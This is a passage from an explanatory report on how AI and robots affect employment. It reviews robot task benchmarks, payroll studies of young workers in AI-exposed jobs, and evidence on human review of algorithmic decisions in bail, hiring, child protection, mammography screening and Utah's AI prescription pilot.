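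Success also varies widely between tasks that look alike. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, reports that the model's predecessor, with human-like hands, succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts at screwing one in.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, by writing code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks in a simulator, then ten scored runs per task in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a moving cart. Yet in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into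 the washing machine.

These failures are a poor basis for long-term predictions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tests for humanoids said he had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of force. Robots learned these tasks from video alone, after a person had steered them through each one hundreds of times.

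Robots are still slow and expensive on hard tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a real-robot test, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. A person earning $25 an hour costs $12.50 for the same half hour and would usually finish much sooner. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that if progress since September continues for a year, the best model will finish nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 per success. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. Three months of progress is a short basis for a one-year projection, but robots get steadily cheaper even at the slower pace.

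### One person for many robots

A robot that fails occasionally can still replace most of the people who did its job, if someone can help it remotely. Driverless taxis already work this way. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the taxi company Cruise, said its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 per cent, 20 cars take up 60 per cent of one assistant's time, which leaves some slack for when two cars need help at once.

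Cruise has since closed. Waymo, which runs a much larger service, said in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars, for example to confirm whether a road is closed, while the cars drive themselves. This staffing ratio does not measure how often the cars send requests.

Averages also understate how many assistants a fleet needs, because robots running the same software tend to get stuck at the same time. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at once, the replies slowed, and some cars blocked junctions.

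Physical work will probably keep needing people for some years where objects vary and mistakes injure someone. A robot that lifted residents safely 96 per cent of the time would drop someone once in every 25 lifts. But the work may need very few people. If driverless taxis needed help 0.3 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent, one assistant could look after 200 cars, and a fleet ten times as large would need no more assistants than before.

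## Employment records: which jobs have grown and which have shrunk

Economists have decades of records for studying robots but only about four years for generative AI, counting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Payroll records and national surveys cover hiring and pay, which workplace trials leave out, but they rarely show who used AI. Most researchers therefore compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could hardly affect.

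### How researchers sort occupations

The most widely used measure of AI exposure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who published it in 2024. Experts and GPT-4 judged, for each task in an occupation, whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. The score is

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 is the share of tasks that the model could speed up this much by itself, and E2 is the share for which it would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, four of each kind, scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. In the Norwegian version that Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, use, building caretakers score 0, nurses 0.34, office clerks 0.60 and one large group of software developers 0.77. Researchers then rank the occupations and usually divide them into fifths.

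A high score means AI could save time, after which the worker may be replaced or become more valuable. The Anthropic Economic Index tries to separate these cases by looking at how people use Claude. A model matches each conversation to a task from a standard American list of what each occupation does. The model labels the conversation as automation if the user hands over the task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if the user learns, asks for feedback or works through several versions. In January 2026, Anthropic classed just over half of conversations in its chat app as augmentation. In September 2025, it had classed 77 per cent of uses by businesses that connect Claude to their own software as automation.

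The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe a style of conversation, and the effect on the worker can be the opposite of what the label suggests. A lawyer who hands all routine contract checks to Claude and spends the time on difficult negotiations may be able to charge more, though the index counts this as automation. The index counts it as augmentation when a beginner works with Claude until the result matches an expert's, which may lower the expert's pay. The user may not even work in the occupation, since a tenant who asks for help with a lease adds to the count for legal work.

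Both kinds of measure also start from a fixed list of existing tasks, so they miss new kinds of work. Averaging over tasks hides how varied a job is. Hernæs and Kostøl point out that losing two tasks out of three may end a narrow job, while losing the same share of a varied job may free the worker for the remaining tasks. The measures also give conflicting results. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the company began surveying users in April 2026 because it could not see what happened to their work outside the conversations.

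### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential study of these questions, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million American workers. The study follows the firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

The records show no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs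 (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent among those aged 35 to 49.

The gap in young people's employment opened because firms hired fewer of them. Job losses contributed little. After 2022 young people left their employers less often, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth.

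Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels to compare automation with augmentation, which they called "complementary usage". Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 per cent weaker employment growth among 22 to 25 year olds, and the effect was weaker among older workers. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where use was mostly complementary. The rise was clearest among workers over 40, at about 2 per cent per standard deviation, while results for young workers were mixed in later releases of Anthropic's index. Base pay hardly differed by exposure to AI, but the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

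Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed occupations were already on a different path, which makes the cause harder to identify. Employment of young workers in these occupations boomed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 came after exposed jobs had returned to their usual position in late 2022, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

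Education is a more serious problem because exposed jobs tend to employ graduates. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 per cent. The smaller figure is closer to AI's effect if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

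National surveys also show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate was too small to rule out a gap of zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's weights may account for some of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside its sample.

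Rising interest rates are the most popular rival explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll result, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which applies today's exposure scores to government employment records from earlier downturns, shows similar falls before language models could have been responsible. Relative to older workers and less exposed industries, employment of young workers in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions but have not this time,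 which favours the AI explanation.

The records are good evidence that exposed occupations have become harder for young Americans to enter, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The link with automated use and the continued widening of the gap in 2026 both suggest AI is responsible, but neither rules out some other change that hurt young graduates.

### Studies that find little, or the opposite

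Unemployment figures barely show this pattern. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This is compatible with the payroll study, because young workers make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Government surveys also assign unemployed people to their last occupation, so a graduate who has never had a job does not appear in either figure.

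Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, even counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. It also had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Many recent graduates may have taken other kinds of work, and someone who trained as a programmer but now manages a shop counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

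Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Hernæs and Kostøl used records of the whole Norwegian private sector up to February 2026 and found that employment had grown by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Employment had weakened among young software developers, but not clearly among young workers across all the most exposed occupations. The study's youngest age group was 21 to 30, which could hide a decline among those just starting out.

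Studies of exposure cannot show whether the firms that hired fewer people were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this because they linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, journalism and customer support. By December 2024, using chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than 2 per cent on average. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

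Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote AI, about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots for work. The study therefore compares more AI use with less, which would make any effect look smaller.

Newer Danish evidence suggests the opposite. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025 their employment was about 11 per cent below its earlier trend, relative to firms without AI. They had cut hiring, mainly in occupations exposed to AI, but had not changed wages. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The gap grew steadily, so a study that ended in 2024 would have found a smaller one. However, each firm's trend is based on 2021 and 2022 alone, and firms that grew unusually fast in those two years would probably have slowed down even without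 AI.

In America, the firms that use AI most seem to have grown. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combined spending records from Ramp, a company payment card provider, with staffing data from Revelio Labs for 21,559 firms. The firms that spent most on AI increased employment by about 10 per cent after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12 per cent. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) reports that the bottom two thirds of adopters did not grow.

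### Who adopts, and where the workers go

A firm's reasons for adopting AI may also affect how many people it hires. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Ramp's heavy spenders were already larger and faster-growing, and that nearly all the gains were at technology firms. Heavy spending meant an average of $33.67 per employee a month, or about $40,000 a year for a firm of 100 people. It seems unlikely that so small a sum created ten jobs. The heavy spenders may instead have been ambitious firms that were about to expand. When Kharazian and colleagues compared firms with similar past growth, adopters still grew faster, but this comparison does not account for firms that had just raised money or won a large contract. A small Danish firm, on the other hand, might adopt AI to avoid hiring.

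Workers and customers also move between firms. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, suggested that people whom AI adopters would have hired had found jobs elsewhere. That would explain why the bank sees less hiring at adopters but no clear effect on total employment. In the American data, adopters could instead be taking staff and customers from their rivals, as the French firms with robots seem to have done.

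AI can reduce hiring at a firm that does not use it. Suppose a retailer starts writing its advertisements with AI and stops paying an agency for them. The retailer uses the savings to hire two more buyers, while the agency leaves five junior posts empty. Comparing firms that use AI with those that do not would suggest that AI creates jobs, while comparing occupations would show fewer junior copywriters. This could partly explain why the decline among young Danes did not follow their own employers' use of AI. Evidence from freelance markets, where clients can stop buying at once, is consistent with this. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, cites research in which demand for writing, translation and similar skills fell by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or rose.

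### What headcounts reveal about complementarity

A machine that complements workers in the economic sense should raise their pay, their employment or both. Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fell behind while their base pay kept pace, which suggests that employers wanted fewer of them. Employment of workers over 40 in jobs with complementary AI use rose slightly, but their pay did not clearly rise, so the evidence that AI complements them is weak. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), a different kind of study, found that earnings had risen in more exposed occupations.

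A fall in headcount does not show whether AI took over the work or made each worker so productive that fewer could meet the demand. The second outcome depends on how many more orders lower prices bring in. Payrolls also do not record whether decisions improved, so they contain no evidence about synergy.

Technology raises demand for labour most reliably by creating new tasks, and the Danish survey is more informative about these than the payrolls are. About 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on tasks that did not exist before, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Some of these tasks involved checking AI's output for quality or compliance. The new tasks had not yet measurably changed hours or pay.

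### Fewer beginners, and later fewer reviewers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the age gap depends on what kind of knowledge a job needs. Codified knowledge is the kind people can write down and teach, such as the rules for depreciating a machine. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as an auditor's sense that a client's stock figures are too neat. Language models learn from text, so they should compete most with beginners, who have mostly codified knowledge, and help experienced staff, who also have tacit knowledge.

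To test this, the researchers scored occupations on codified knowledge, using education requirements, and on tacit knowledge, using required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. After an adjustment for education, the second result remains significant but the first does not, which is unsurprising because education is part of the codified knowledge score. Another, simpler reason for the age gap is that people who don't yet have a job suffer most when firms stop recruiting, whatever the cause.

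The explanation also has to fit the workplace trials, in which AI often helped beginners most. That should make beginners better value for their wages. Perhaps employers have used the gain to manage with fewer of them, or perhaps the systems firms now buy do beginners' work instead of advising them. The employment records cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Employers also use entry-level jobs to train people and find candidates for promotion, as Meng and Chen note. Suppose a firm hires 20 junior auditors a year and a quarter of them stay long enough to become senior reviewers. If it starts hiring 12 instead, it will eventually gain three new reviewers a year rather than five, but the drop will take about a decade to appear. Until then, its accounts will show only lower costs. No study has yet tracked the reduced hiring for long enough to measure this effect. By the time one does,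 firms may need fewer reviewers because AI has improved, or trainees may learn from simulated cases.

The market may not correct the problem in time. A firm that trains a junior pays for years of work that AI might do more cheaply, and a competitor can then hire the trained worker away. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, even if they will all need people who can tell when the software is wrong. Juniors who are hired may also learn less if AI does the work they would have practiced on.

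## Systems in use: where human review of algorithmic decisions has helped

A shortage of experienced reviewers matters most where their reviews improve decisions. Courts, employers, hospitals and child protection agencies have had people review algorithmic recommendations for years, so researchers can study what happened when reviewers disagreed with the recommendations. But for many of the people concerned, nobody knows what the right decision would have been, a problem that laboratory experiments usually avoid.

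### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime. Recruiters rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a child protection agency may hear nothing more about a family it chose not to investigate.

In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15 per cent) miss court or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released, nine of whom got into trouble. The judge jailed the other ten, so their behaviour on release is unknown. If none of them would have got into trouble, the algorithm's failure rate would be 9 in 80 (11 per cent), which is better than the judge's, but if all ten would have, it would be 19 in 80 (24 per cent), which is much worse.

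Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Under the two extreme assumptions, anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of the judges could have done worse than the city's algorithm.

The researchers narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which in effect gives each judge on a shift a random selection of cases. Suppose that, among defendants with risk scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80 per cent see 10 per cent get into trouble, and judges who release 90 per cent see 12 per cent. A straight line through those points gives 14 per cent for a judge who releases the whole group. An algorithm with that cut-off would also release the whole group, so its estimated failure rate is 14 per cent. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs, then compared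 each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Without matching release rates, a harsh judge would look accurate simply because people in jail can't miss court. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but other ways of drawing it gave similar results.

### The few judges who beat the algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with an algorithm working alone. One of its methods starts with people whom lenient judges released, because their outcomes are on record. The algorithm then picks people from this group to jail until it has jailed as many as a stricter judge would. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), one such simulation suggested that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without putting more people in jail.

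In practice, judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Angelova and colleagues studied this arrangement in a city whose algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 54 per cent of its recommendations to jail and 12 per cent of its recommendations to release.

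Most of these overrides did harm. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 15 per cent, under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

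The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The better judges seem to have differed in how they used contextual information. The report on each defendant also described the charges and sometimes mentioned homelessness or signs of mental illness, and the score used none of this. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

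Weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been charged with a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. These findings fit well with Meehl's distinction between a broken leg and a hunch.

But part of the better judges' advantage may have come from how they responded to risk, as well as how well they predicted it. They more often required addiction treatment or counselling as a condition of release, which could have kept some defendants out of trouble. The algorithm advised only on whether to jail or release defendants.

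### Overrides with a different aim

Counting overrides as right or wrong assumes that the reviewer shares the goal the algorithm was designed for. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that more low-risk offenders could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they still imprisoned more than half of the people recommended for an alternative.

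Across the state, the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars stayed about the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were lenient with young people, who reoffend more and therefore get high scores. After judges began using the score, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. Many of these overrides would count as errors in a test of accuracy, though the judges may have known the risk and accepted it.

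Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Weighing one effect against the other requires a view about punishment as well as a forecast.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges in bail studies also make fewer prediction errors than researchers think, because they too are reluctant to jail the young. This objection is weaker for the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law allows those judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, and because the results were similar within age groups.

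Judges' discretion had a less defensible effect in the Virginia courts where the score influenced sentences most. Black defendants' sentences rose relative to White defendants', partly because judges were more often lenient toward White defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

### Recruiters who ignored the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The typical recruit stayed only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms bought an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let recruiters hire whomever they liked.

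The firms introduced the test at different branches at different times, which let the researchers compare people hired in the same period at branches with and without it, after adjusting for lasting differences between branches. In this case of augmentation, recruits stayed about 25 per cent longer when the branch used the test.

Recruiters' overrides seem to have reduced that gain. The researchers counted it as an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one while a yellow or green one was. Among recruiters with similar applicants to choose from, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than that of colleagues at the same branch hired people who stayed in the job for about 6 per cent less time.

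Outcomes are missing for the applicants whom recruiters passed over, except for those who got a job at the same branch in a later month. The researchers compared these later hires with the people hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The applicants hired as exceptions do not seem to have been more productive either, at least among the quarter of hires for whom the firms had output data.

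The firms did not record job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all declined the job would appear to have ignored the test. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. The researchers also warn that a recruiter's knowledge may be worth more in skilled work or teamwork. The workers in this study each did one simple task alone, which is close to ideal for a test.

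### Child protection hotlines

Human review appears to have helped in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 they have also seen a risk score that a model calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong data, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

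This is unusually direct evidence that reviewers on the job can notice an algorithm's mistakes. But faulty data may produce scores that plainly don't fit the family, and those are probably easier to catch than the errors a model makes when working normally.

Screeners also narrowed a racial gap. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and White children whom the county investigated was 9 per cent; it would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm. This does not prove that the screeners were more accurate. They may have spared Black families needless investigations, or they may have overlooked some Black children in danger, and the county has little information about the families it did not investigate.

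*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, avoids part of this problem. Child protection workers saw an algorithm's risk score for only some reports, chosen at random. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the score, and hospital records show serious injuries whether or not the agency investigated. The workers do not seem to have achieved this just by investigating the children with the highest scores. Like the hiring study, this is stronger evidence of augmentation than of synergy.

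Screeners may do better than bail judges because they hear a caller describe what happened, while the model works from past records. The judges mostly decided from a report that contained all the facts behind the algorithm's score and few others. This explanation fits the theory of error correlation, but nobody has tested it by giving judges more information or screeners less.

### Breast screening in Sweden

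The best evidence for a working arrangement comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, which were about a tenth of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists looked at the images without the marks first.

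Under these rules, 100 mammograms need about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45 per cent. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual reduction of 44 per cent, counting meetings to discuss difficult cases.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Many missed tumours eventually cause symptoms, so this rate captures much of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

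| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

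The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, which they defined in advance as leading to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial met its target. But the reduction is not statistically significant (p = 0.41) and could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the programme can save nearly half of the reading without a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish that fewer women will have a missed cancer.

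The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but may overstate the benefit to patients. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, and detecting those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes a favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would make the benefit clearer.

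The trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist and a program, adding a second radiologist for the riskiest tenth of cases. It did not test synergy, because the program never worked alone. In economic terms, the program was a substitute for most second readings. Sixteen radiologists at one centre did all the reading, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, so a clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

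### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that hospitals should divide work this way more often. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements they propose. AI can prepare a case, for example by summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can interpret the scan first and leave the report to AI. Or the hospital can divide the cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest.

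Some scientists have suggested dividing work between radiologists and AI because, they say, radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes their view that merging the two roles leads to both neglect of the machine's advice and automation bias. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a good program failed to make radiologists more accurate on average, which supports this explanation.

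MASAI supports the remedy only in part. The program determined how much human attention each mammogram got, but a radiologist still read every one and could see its score. Rajpurkar and Topol would also let AI clear normal scans without a radiologist. Earlier studies of the same program, which Lång and colleagues cite, found that 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. If radiologists read only the mammograms that scored 10, screening would miss roughly one in eight to one in ten of those cancers. A clinic could miss fewer by letting the program clear only the lowest scores, but MASAI tested neither arrangement. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy and patients' outcomes before hospitals settle on an arrangement.

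### Checking a sample in Utah

In 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions by itself. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the program to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs a patient is already prescribed.

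Doctors' oversight of Utah's AI prescription renewal program loosens in stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the program's decisions for the first 250 patients as it makes them, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10 per cent. If 250 is the total for all drugs, doctors will see only one or two renewals per drug on average, and may not see some drugs at all before the program works unsupervised.

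Checking a sample of decisions takes little work but can miss rare errors. If doctors check 250 prescription renewals and find no dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,250 clean checks, it could still be about 0.24 per cent. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the program handles 10,000, about ten patients will get a dangerous renewal. Doctors who check a random tenth of the renewals have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these errors, and probably only after the patient has the drug.

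Reviewing a prescription before it goes out can protect that patient, while reviewing a sample later mainly protects future patients, and only if someone can suspend the program when reviewers find a problem. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepts that renewals look like a modest first step but calls the pilot a flawed model for regulators. The staged design is a sensible way to collect evidence. Whether the stages are long enough depends on how rare and how serious the errors are, which Utah could not have known when it set their length.

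### What useful review seems to need

Contextual information has the most support of the conditions that recur in these cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested it directly by randomly assigning whether radiologists saw a patient's clinical history, and seeing it improved accuracy. For judges and call screeners, its importance is inferred from who did well. Information alone is not enough, since the weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones.

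Feedback on past overrides is a plausible remedy, but none of these studies tested it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling recruiters more about how their hires turn out, because most recruiters in their study did not supervise the people they chose. But the missing-outcome problem affects reviewers as well as researchers. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a jailed one who would have stayed out of trouble, so ordinary feedback pushes judges towards harshness. Radiologists in a screening programme can get fuller feedback, because further tests soon show whether they were right to call a woman back, and many missed cancers appear later.

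The case for giving reviewers enough time also rests on inference. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. That may explain why so few of them improved on the algorithm, but nobody tested this by giving some judges more time than others. MASAI freed radiologists' time but did not test whether they used it to read the remaining mammograms more carefully.

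Researchers have tested how authority and blame affect reviewers' decisions, but not whether more authority makes those decisions more accurate. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have. A recommendation can change this by shielding the judge from some of the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and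 new arrests hardly changed. The legal power to override a recommendation is therefore of limited use if reviewers expect to be blamed for one kind of mistake and not the other.

Giving reviewers only a small share of cases also seems sensible, but no study has isolated the effect. MASAI concentrated second readings on a tenth of mammograms, but it also gave radiologists scores and marks, so any of these could have produced the gain. The evidence on limiting overrides is mixed. Recruiters who made more exceptions did worse, but the better and weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. A cap would have prevented many bad overrides, but it would also have blocked some by the six or so judges who improved on the algorithm. A court would have trouble exempting those judges, because even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

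## Failed systems and the legal duty of human oversight

In three welfare scandals of the 2010s, governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and official investigators later worked out why. Bail judges can read a defendant's file and reject an algorithm's recommendation, even if they sometimes do so badly, but the officials nearest these decisions often lacked the information, authority or incentive to do the same. European and British law now relies on human oversight to prevent this kind of harm.

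### Robodebt

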